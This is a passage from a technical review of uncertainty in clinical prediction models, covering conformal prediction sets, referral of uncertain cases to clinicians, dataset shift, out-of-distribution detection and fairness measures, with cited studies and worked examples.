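Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age, sex and disease stage. This number, the effective sample size, is easy to understand but can mislead, because the model determines who counts as similar. A model that ignored every finding and gave all patients the average risk of death would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each of them. Logistic regression produces high numbers partly because it assumes that each finding has much the same effect in everyone, so data from quite different people can inform one patient's estimate. The number is only meaningful if the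 model's assumptions are roughly right. For some very low-risk patients, the effective sample size was larger than the whole training set.

### Whether the best estimate is all a decision needs

Decision theory offers an argument for ignoring this variation. With the same B and H that set the decision threshold, treating a patient with risk p is worth p × B − (1 − p) × H on average. This is linear in p, so only the average of the possible risks matters. A patient whose risk is certainly 30% and a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should therefore get the same treatment.

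Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) make this argument about the net benefit of whole models in *Decision curve analysis*. Their example is a statistician choosing between two buses to the station. The first arrives in time for the train on 70% of trips and the second on 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to choose one. A doctor deciding on treatment is in much the same position, since waiting for certainty leaves the patient untreated for now.

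Riley and colleagues reply that ignoring a model's uncertainty can make the average wrong. They describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average across the bootstrap models is 4.7%, which reverses the decision. The example is correct, but the stakes are small because, with a risk so close to his threshold, biopsy and no biopsy are almost equally good choices by the man's own standard.

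They also suggest that a doctor may want more information if, say, 60% of a patient's possible risks are on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other. This is less convincing when the information would come from another test for the disease, because a test of known accuracy is as useful for a patient whose risk is certainly 30% as for one whose risk is uncertain but averages 30%. The width of the interval matters more for research. Vickers and colleagues advise acting on the best estimate now and collecting more data if there is a real possibility the model does harm.

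The width also matters when a doctor has evidence that the simple calculation leaves out. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk, but an experienced doctor who has examined the patient thinks it is closer to 30%. If the estimate has an effective sample size of 12, the doctor's judgment should probably count for more. If the sample size is 2,500 and the model has done well on local patients, the doctor should have a specific reason to disagree, such as a finding that the model doesn't use.

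## Prediction sets and models that refer uncertain cases to a clinician

A doctor working out why a patient is short of breath must weigh several diagnoses, but a single risk estimate with an interval covers only one. A prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A long list means the model can't narrow down the possibilities. A model can also abstain, leaving the case to a clinician when its uncertainty is high. Both tools are useful only if the model's uncertainty is higher for patients who are harder to diagnose.

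### Building a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common method, split conformal prediction. The method needs a trained model and calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whom the developers kept out of training. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants its prediction sets to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

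1. Run the model on each calibration case and find the probability it gives to the true diagnosis. The score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, the position is (n + 1) × the target, rounded up, and here that is 100 × 0.9.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and list each one that scores at or below the cut-off.

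If the cut-off is 0.85, the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for chronic lung disease gets a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with a 95% probability of pneumonia gets a set containing only pneumonia.

This works because, if the new patient is like the 99 calibration cases, the unknown score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score lands in one of the top ten places, which happens 10% of the time.

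This argument holds even for an inaccurate model, which still reaches 90% but with longer sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set listing every diagnosis would reach any target, so a good method also has to give short sets for easy patients and long ones for hard patients. The guarantee doesn't cover this, so developers have to check it separately.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital has only one. With 99 calibration cases, the true long-run rate would usually be between 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

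### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them would make no statistical difference. Dataset shift, which can occur when a model is moved to another hospital, can violate this assumption.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) used 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India, to build five models that detect chronic kidney disease. One was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates ill patients from healthy ones, and another was naive Bayes, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence. All five models had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on 61 held-out patients. Eniolade used another 60 patients to calibrate prediction sets meant to contain the correct answer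 90% of the time, then tested the models and prediction sets on 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had the disease. In the table, coverage is the share of sets that contained the correct answer.

| | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients given a single answer | AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% | 0.51 |
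| Boosted trees | 97% | 23% | 47% | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% | 0.48 |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% | 0.48 |

Logistic regression gave a single answer for each of the 97 Boston patients and was right about 23. Exactly 23 had kidney disease, so it probably labelled everyone as ill. Its 80% coverage in Vellore was also below target. Eniolade attributes this to the model's poor calibration, but the coverage guarantee holds for badly calibrated models too. With so few patients, chance is a likelier explanation.

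The Boston data came from a small demonstration set, and Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, not a proper external validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every Boston patient, so typical values from Vellore took their place. Kidney disease was also much rarer in Boston (24% of patients) than in Vellore (63%). That difference could make the predicted probabilities badly wrong, but it can't by itself explain an AUROC near 0.5. The result is especially odd because the Boston diagnoses came from a formula based on creatinine, a blood test that was also one of the models' inputs. Either other inputs outweighed creatinine or some inputs didn't mean the same thing in both datasets. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a carefully adapted model would perform at a new hospital.

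It shows how a failed guarantee can look to a doctor. Four of the five models still gave a single answer to at least 80% of the Boston patients. Only the boosted trees gave much warning, because slightly more than half of their sets were empty, meaning that neither answer passed the cut-off. Measuring coverage is a good way to detect the failure, as Eniolade argues, but a hospital can calculate it only after learning the true diagnoses.

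### Average coverage and coverage in one group

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the sets often fail for one group. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 45% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the hospital meets its target even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 55% of patients in the smaller group.

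Ideally, the 90% would hold for each individual patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee this with usefully small sets unless it makes assumptions about the data. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare average coverage to the average survival rate for a cancer, and coverage for an individual patient to that patient's chance of survival. A hospital can realistically aim for an intermediate goal, adequate coverage in each patient group that matters clinically.

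Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked this for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, including protein levels and memory scores up to four years ahead. Because these are numbers, the method puts a band around each forecast instead of listing diagnoses. The researchers used two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, and two forecasting models. For attributes such as genetic risk and severity, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at the results. They then compared one band width for everyone with a separate width for each group. These are some results from the smaller cohort, with a target of 95%:

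| | One width for everyone | Separate width per group | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| More severe dementia | 88% | 73% | 95% |

In 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, at least one of the two standard methods covered the high-risk group too rarely. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to the single width, but its main table shows that many came from separate widths.

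A single band width is too narrow for people with severe disease because their forecasts are less accurate, and collecting more data doesn't change that. Separate widths for each group fail when a group has too few calibration patients. With only four, even a band wide enough for all of them will include a fifth patient just 80% of the time, and a group needs at least 19 to reach 95%. Below that size, the strict version of the method gives an infinitely wide band, which a doctor can't use, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest error seen so far instead.

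Their combined method pools more calibration data and gives each group its own width, which is never narrower than the general one. It reached the target for people with severe dementia, but with bands about 1.6 times as wide as the pooled general ones. Prediction sets have the same trade-off. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) found that several methods for protecting patient groups produced much larger sets. A hospital can have reliable sets for the patients who are hardest to diagnose, but those sets may not narrow the diagnosis much.

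### Choosing when to withhold an answer

A prediction set that lists every diagnosis, or none, in effect gives no answer. Many systems do this more directly by withholding any answer whose uncertainty is above a cut-off.

To choose the cut-off, developers rank past patients with known outcomes by how uncertain the model is about each one, then plot the model's error rate against the share of cases it answers. If the uncertainty measure works, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases. In this hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000 X-rays and clinicians read the ones it doesn't answer.

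| Share the model answers | Model's errors | Model's error rate | Clinicians' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 48 | 6% | 30 | 78 |
| 60% | 18 | 3% | 52 | 70 |
| 40% | 8 | 2% | 66 | 74 |

The model's error rate is lowest when it handles 40% of the X-rays, but the model and clinicians together make the fewest errors when it handles 60%. Lowering the model's share from 60% to 40% sends clinicians another 200 X-rays, on which they make 14 errors and the model would have made 10. The curve doesn't show this difference because it leaves out the clinicians' errors.

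Kompa and colleagues describe two ways to set the cut-off for referral. A hospital can fix the highest error rate it will accept and let the model answer as many cases as it can within that limit. Or it can decide how bad a referral is compared with a wrong answer. If a referral is a fifth as bad, the model should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%. This simple version treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas a decision threshold is meant to account for the difference between them.

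Breast screening provides an encouraging example. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed letting software decide the clear cases without a clinician and sending the others to radiologists. Dutch researchers later tried the idea on 41,469 stored mammograms, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They chose the cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38% of exams, and two radiologists read each of the rest. The strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read everything, and recalled about as many women. The software's AUROC was 0.96 on exams it classed as certain and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty tracked its errors.

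### When abstention leaves worse answers behind

A model isn't always more uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested abstention on models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients from health records, chest X-rays, or both. They withheld the most uncertain answers first and measured the AUROC on the rest, averaging over many cut-offs.

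| | AUROC, all cases answered | Average AUROC with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Both combined (MedFuse) | 0.74 | 0.71 |

For three of the 25 conditions, MedFuse ranked the remaining patients better as it withheld more answers, but for at least four others, its ranking was close to chance.

The way the study measured uncertainty may explain much of this. Uncertainty was greatest at a predicted risk of 50% and fell towards 0% and 100%. Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients and the model gives nobody a risk above 40%. The patients nearest to 50% are then the ones at highest predicted risk, including most of the ill patients whom the model ranked correctly. Abstention removes these patients first, while ill patients with a predicted risk of 2% stay in because their predictions count as certain. The measure also doesn't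 depend on the decision threshold. If doctors treat at a risk of 10%, a patient at exactly 10% is the hardest to decide about, but the prediction would count as fairly certain.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure of abstention to poor calibration. MedFuse's average calibration error was about 2% over all patients but 49% among those who had the condition, and the model tended to do worse under abstention on conditions where its error in ill patients was higher. The 49% doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model can also have a high error among ill patients. If it gives 100 patients a 10% risk, ten of them will have the condition, and by this method its error for those ten is 90%. The figure does show that MedFuse often gave low risks to people who were ill, which is why abstention failed to refer them to a clinician.

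The researchers also trained MedFuse to give more weight to errors on patients with rare conditions. Its average AUROC with abstention rose from 0.71 to 0.76, but its overall calibration error more than doubled, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. These results all come from one intensive care dataset. The study also didn't measure how well clinicians would have judged the withheld cases, so a worse ranking of the remaining patients doesn't prove that the model and clinicians together would have done worse.

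### Rules that compare the model with the clinician

The X-ray example suggests that a better rule is to refer a patient only when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right. CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI company DeepMind, applied this rule to medical images. It is described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). CoDoC was designed to work with any finished model and needs only a confidence score from the model. It learns from past cases that record the score, the clinician's opinion and the true result, from a biopsy for example. For each score, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right about ill and healthy patients separately. It then refers patients in the score ranges where the clinicians did better, given the chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity.

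CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single answer that is more likely to work on new cases than one found by trying many cut-offs and keeping the best. The dataset used to fit the rule for UK breast screening had only 243 cancers, and with so few, many different cut-offs can do equally well on past cases but perform differently on new ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women. The usual process of two readers, with a further opinion when needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. The software alone was worse on both measures. When CoDoC chose between the software's reading and the radiologists', sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%, and radiologists' workload fell by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers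 showed that no rule based on confidence scores could have helped much. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical because CoDoC only chose between readings that already existed.

Later systems have followed the same approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* used it to grade liver scarring and reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

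Much of the research on rules for referring cases to a clinician uses simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. Radiologists alone, the AI alone and radiologists with AI were all about 92% accurate. A rule that chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist was no better, at 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

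This large gain may have little to do with uncertainty. The rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It seems to have learned which kind of reader is best at each finding, not which images are hard. Sun and colleagues also had to combine readings from up to ten radiologists and treat them as one expert's, because different people had read different images, so the result may not hold for a single radiologist on duty.

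### Workload, hard cases and silence

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that few medical applications use measures of uncertainty in practice. Hospitals have therefore had little chance to see the drawbacks of abstention firsthand.

The most obvious drawback of referral is the work it returns to clinicians, and the amount depends heavily on the method. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral rules for finding fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Both reached the same F1 score, but one referred 36% of patients and the other 69%. These figures also don't measure clinicians' time, and referred cases are likely to take longer than average. The Dutch mammography researchers say that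 further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed to show how much reading time their strategy saves.

Abstention also removes the model's help where a clinician might most want it. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, and radiologists also find dense tissue hard to read. A specialist with time to spare may manage well without the model's advice, but a junior doctor alone at night may not. Similarly, when a sepsis model gives no score overnight, the nurse has no more information than before.

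Clinicians may also infer something from the absence of a prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the others, the software withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

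For conditions where the model was wrong or withheld its answer, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Withholding the prediction recovered part of this lost accuracy. But clinicians who were told that the model had withheld its answer failed to treat ill patients significantly more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

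The message did not mean that. Between the three cases without AI and the six with it, everyone in that group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could go either way and that they should judge for themselves. Some may still have taken the lack of a warning as mild reassurance. A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The result also casts some doubt on the mammography studies, which assume that radiologists would read a referred exam exactly as they had read it before.

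Kompa and colleagues suggest that a model could still show its answer, with a clear warning that the answer is unreliable. Clinicians would then have less reason to guess what a missing answer means, but they would also see the wrong predictions again. Seeing those predictions lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points in this experiment, which didn't test whether a warning would prevent the drop.

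## Unfamiliar patients, new hospitals and differences between patient groups

A model's own uncertainty estimates are a poor safeguard for patients unlike those in its training data, because the model can be wrong with high confidence. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can arise when a hospital installs a model developed elsewhere, or at the original hospital as patients, treatments and equipment change.

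### Four kinds of shift

*Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes shift using two quantities. P(X) is how often each combination of findings occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely the disease is in a patient with those findings.

A different mix of patients changes P(X) but may not change P(Y | X). For example, a hospital that serves several nursing homes might adopt a pneumonia model developed mostly on middle-aged adults. The model will predict well there only if it learned the correct risk for 90-year-olds, and its training data may have included very few of them.

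A different disease rate is easy to correct for if the disease looks the same in both places. Suppose 20% of the training patients had the disease, but only 5% of the new hospital's patients have it. The odds of disease before any findings fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so the hospital should multiply every patient's predicted odds by 4/19. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%. This is the simplest form of recalibration, and it won't be enough if the new hospital's cases are also milder or at an earlier stage.

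P(Y | X) changes when the relation between signs and disease changes. In a specialist memory clinic, a low score on a memory test might usually mean Alzheimer's disease, while in a clinic with many depressed patients it would more often have another cause. New diagnostic criteria can have a similar effect. Recalibration can't correct for these changes, because the model may now rank patients in the wrong order.

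When equipment or record-keeping changes, the data look different even though the patients are the same. A new scanner may produce darker images, or new software may store a missing test result as zero. Huang and colleagues class scanner differences as a change in P(X), but the best remedy is often to fix the data before they reach the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a narrative review, reports that differences in how scanner makers label their image files caused 43% of first attempts to install AI software for prostate MRI to fail. In all seven published studies of the software's use in hospitals, its AUROC was lower than in earlier tests, by 5% to 31%.

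Several kinds of shift usually occur together, which may be why the sepsis model needed such different thresholds in four health systems. Most of the 83 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed tested only for technical differences, such as a change of scanner. Fewer tested models at other sites, and fewer still tested them on different populations or over time.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

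Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a clue that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection with it. The best-known example comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, which examined models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The training images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

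Recognising which hospital an image came from is very useful for scoring well on a test. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from those sources, but 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana. The drop suggests that some of the 0.93 came from recognising the hospital, though nobody can say exactly how much.

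Developers can try to remove such clues by training a second network to guess the hospital from the first network's internal features, and adjusting the first network until the guesses fail. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a case in which this cut the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.95 to 0.58, close to chance. The clue was mostly gone, but this AUROC doesn't measure whether diagnoses improved. If one hospital treats sicker patients, removing every trace of the hospital may also remove useful medical information.

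Shortcuts are hard to find because of underspecification: several models can fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting point. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Retraining can reveal the prediction instability described earlier even when the models are tested on familiar patients, whereas these differences became obvious only when the images changed.

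### Stress tests before use

A stress test changes something that could change in practice and measures how much the model's performance drops. For one such test, Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, scanned four each of kiwis, limes, apples and onions with five MRI protocols, then trained models to distinguish them using measurements of shape, brightness and texture. Because the objects never changed, any loss of performance had to come from the scanning or from how people outlined the objects.

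When training and testing used the same protocol, models using only the eight measurements known to be stable across protocols had an average F1 score of 0.98. In the hardest switch between protocols, the eight-measurement model still scored above 0.86, while a model using all 107 measurements fell to 0.29, a loss of about 70%. The paper's abstract reports a smaller loss, 40%, for models using every measurement, perhaps because it averages over several switches. Patients vary far more than apples, so the experiment can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model is safe.

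Hospitals and developers can run similar tests on stored patient data:

- Train the model on all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital.
- Multiply one finding by 10, 100 or 1,000 to imitate an error in units, as Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) did in *Unmasking the Chameleons* to create unfamiliar intensive care patients.
- Retrain the model from several random starts and compare the versions on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.
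- Run the same images on the hospital's own computers. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) treats agreement between computing environments as a separate part of reliability.

Stress tests cover only the changes someone thought of. The pneumonia team might have tested their model on different laboratories and age groups without asking what would happen to asthma patients outside hospital.

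### Checking whether a patient is familiar

Since no one can test every change in advance, some systems also check each patient as the case arrives. The model's stated risk cannot replace this check. Suppose a model learned from patients with lactate levels between 1 and 4 millimoles per litre that the log odds of death equal the lactate level minus 3. A patient with a level of 1 has log odds of −2, or a 12% risk. If another hospital reports the same result in milligrams per decilitre, the number becomes 9, the log odds become 6, and the stated risk is 99.8%. The model has extended its line far beyond the data it learned from, and its answer looks more certain as the number moves further from that data.

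A model that chooses between diagnoses has a related problem, because it has to divide 100% of the probability among the diagnoses it was trained on. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that such a model can confidently label a tumour type absent from training as one of the known types.

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, combine two checks that don't use the model's confidence. The density check asks whether the patient resembles the training data. Their version finds the borders of the training values for each finding, then calculates:

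density score = 1 − (findings outside the borders ÷ all findings)

A patient with 2 of 40 findings outside the borders scores 0.95. The local fit check finds the most similar patients with known outcomes and measures how often the model was right about them. The system accepts a prediction only if both results pass their cut-offs. The second check matters because a patient can be typical of a group for which the model has always made poor predictions.

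This density check tests each finding separately, so it can miss a strange combination of ordinary values, such as a young adult with an old person's bone density. Other detectors measure a patient's distance from the training data using all the findings together.

Nicora and colleagues tested their checks on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it only on men, then applied it to 3,166 other patients, 72% of them women. The model missed 447 of 478 deaths. They also tried using the model's own uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept.

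| | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Predictions set aside | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit | 1,424 | 0 | 1,742 | 477 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 2,139 | 129 | 1,027 | 348 |

Zero errors is impressive, but the checks excluded more than half of the patients, including all but eight of those who died. They accepted about 44% of predictions for women and 47% for men, so they barely flagged women as unfamiliar to the model, even though its training data included no women. The gain probably came mostly from local fit, which removed hard-to-predict patients of either sex.

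### How well detection works now

Software detects unfamiliar images most easily when they are the wrong kind of image. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by the medical AI company VUNO, two programs distinguished standard retinal photographs from other images, including chest X-rays and skin photographs, with an AUROC of 1.00. Both had learned from examples of the unwanted images, but nobody can collect examples of every unexpected image.

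Subtler differences between patient groups are much harder to detect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 detectors on two large sets of intensive care records. When the familiar patients came from one set, the best detectors recognised patients from the other almost perfectly, perhaps partly because the hospitals recorded data differently. But when the familiar patients were over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger, every detector performed close to chance.

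A model's confidence can also fail to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, the model's own confidence distinguished them with an average AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. One model identified surgical instruments in gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image as showing a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs.

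The detector with the highest average, 0.96, measured distance from the training data at several layers of the network. It separated tissue images almost perfectly when the species, scanner and cell type had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it relied heavily on technical differences. A hospital would usually be more worried about an unknown disease in images from a familiar scanner.

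Newer results are mixed. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.90 for similar but unfamiliar images, using a benchmark of very small pictures. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing detectors on disease categories absent from training, in four sets of skin and tissue images. The detectors' average AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.76. When they were set to accept 95% of familiar images, the lowest miss rate for unknown diseases was 73%. Ye and colleagues then added feedback on 5% of cases, which lowered the miss rate to 60% and raised the AUROC to 0.82. This feedback came from the benchmark's correct labels, so feedback from doctors would probably help less.

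A detector can also raise too many alarms at a new hospital. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied this problem in non-medical tabular data. When ordinary cases came from sources absent from the training data, the AUROCs of eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points, because new sources looked much like unknown categories. Random splits had hidden this drop by putting every source in both halves of the data. If medical detectors behave the same way, one tested on a random split could flag many ordinary patients at a new hospital.

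A model can still be right about an unfamiliar patient. One that learned only from older patients might also work well for younger ones, and warnings about all of them would then be a nuisance. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) tests for errors more directly. It ranks scans by how likely the software is to have outlined an organ badly, and compares scans only with others from the same site, so a detector can't score well just by recognising the site.

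### Groups hidden by the overall figure

A model may make worse predictions for some patient groups even when a detector can't identify them as unfamiliar, so hospitals have to check the results for each group separately. The overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in every group. A model can raise it by scoring patients from a group with more disease higher, much as the X-ray model gained from identifying the hospital, even if it ranks patients within each group no better than chance.

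Few developers look for such problems. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 high-impact papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness measure.

A model's performance is hard to check in small patient groups. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 belong to a minority group and four of those 40 are ill. If the model finds three of the four, its sensitivity for that group is 75%, but one more missed case would make it 50%. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found that studies rarely report the margin of error for such comparisons. Checking combinations of age, race and sex leaves even fewer patients in each group, but an 80-year-old Black woman may face a disadvantage that separate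 checks for each characteristic miss.

### When cost stands in for need

Checking a model separately for each group still fails if the label is biased. The standard example is the cost-predicting algorithm described earlier, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of extra help. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

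Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 18% to 47%.

Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health. Checking the scores against costs, which the algorithm was trained to predict, would not have exposed it, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. When the team retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

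### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with a sound label, a hospital must decide what equal treatment means. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A, 200 ill | Group B, 100 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| All patients flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
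| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 47% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in each group, and equalised odds, which also requires the same specificity. It fails predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value, and statistical parity, which requires the same share of flagged patients.

Adjusting the model can't satisfy all four. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives:

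false alarm rate = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

If a model has the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups with different prevalence, its false alarm rates must differ, unless it raises no false alarms. To raise group B's PPV to 67% without missing more cases, the model would have to cut its false alarms there from 90 to 40. Its false alarm rate would then be 4% in group B and 10% in group A. Even a perfect model would fail statistical parity, because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

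*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of measure a policy choice. Equal sensitivity seems to be the priority when the main danger is a missed case, as with sepsis, while predictive value matters more when a flag leads to a harmful treatment. Matos and colleagues point out that measures such as statistical parity don't rely on the outcome labels, so they can be useful when the labels may reflect unequal care, as with the cost algorithm.

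Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. Only 19 were designed for health care, and just one, subgroup net benefit, assessed whether a model leads to better decisions. They recommend comparing AUROCs between groups, and they accept comparisons of calibration if each group also has its own calibration plot. They advise against comparing accuracy or F1, for much the same reasons that those measures are misleading overall. They also suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of insisting on equal performance.

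Net benefit tends to be lower in subgroups where disease is rarer, so a lower value does not by itself show that a model is unfair to a subgroup. At a 10% threshold, the model in the table has a net benefit of 0.151 in group A and 0.070 in group B. Treating everyone would achieve 0.111 in group A and zero in group B, so the model adds 0.040 for group A and 0.070 for group B.

A calculator for urinary infections in feverish young children shows how much fairness in predictions can differ from fairness in outcomes. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if the risk of infection is at least 2%. The first version used race as an input, which a 2022 version replaced with the length of the fever and any earlier urinary infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that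 the change made sensitivity significantly more equal between Black children and others. Among 112 Black children, it also added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed it for seven.

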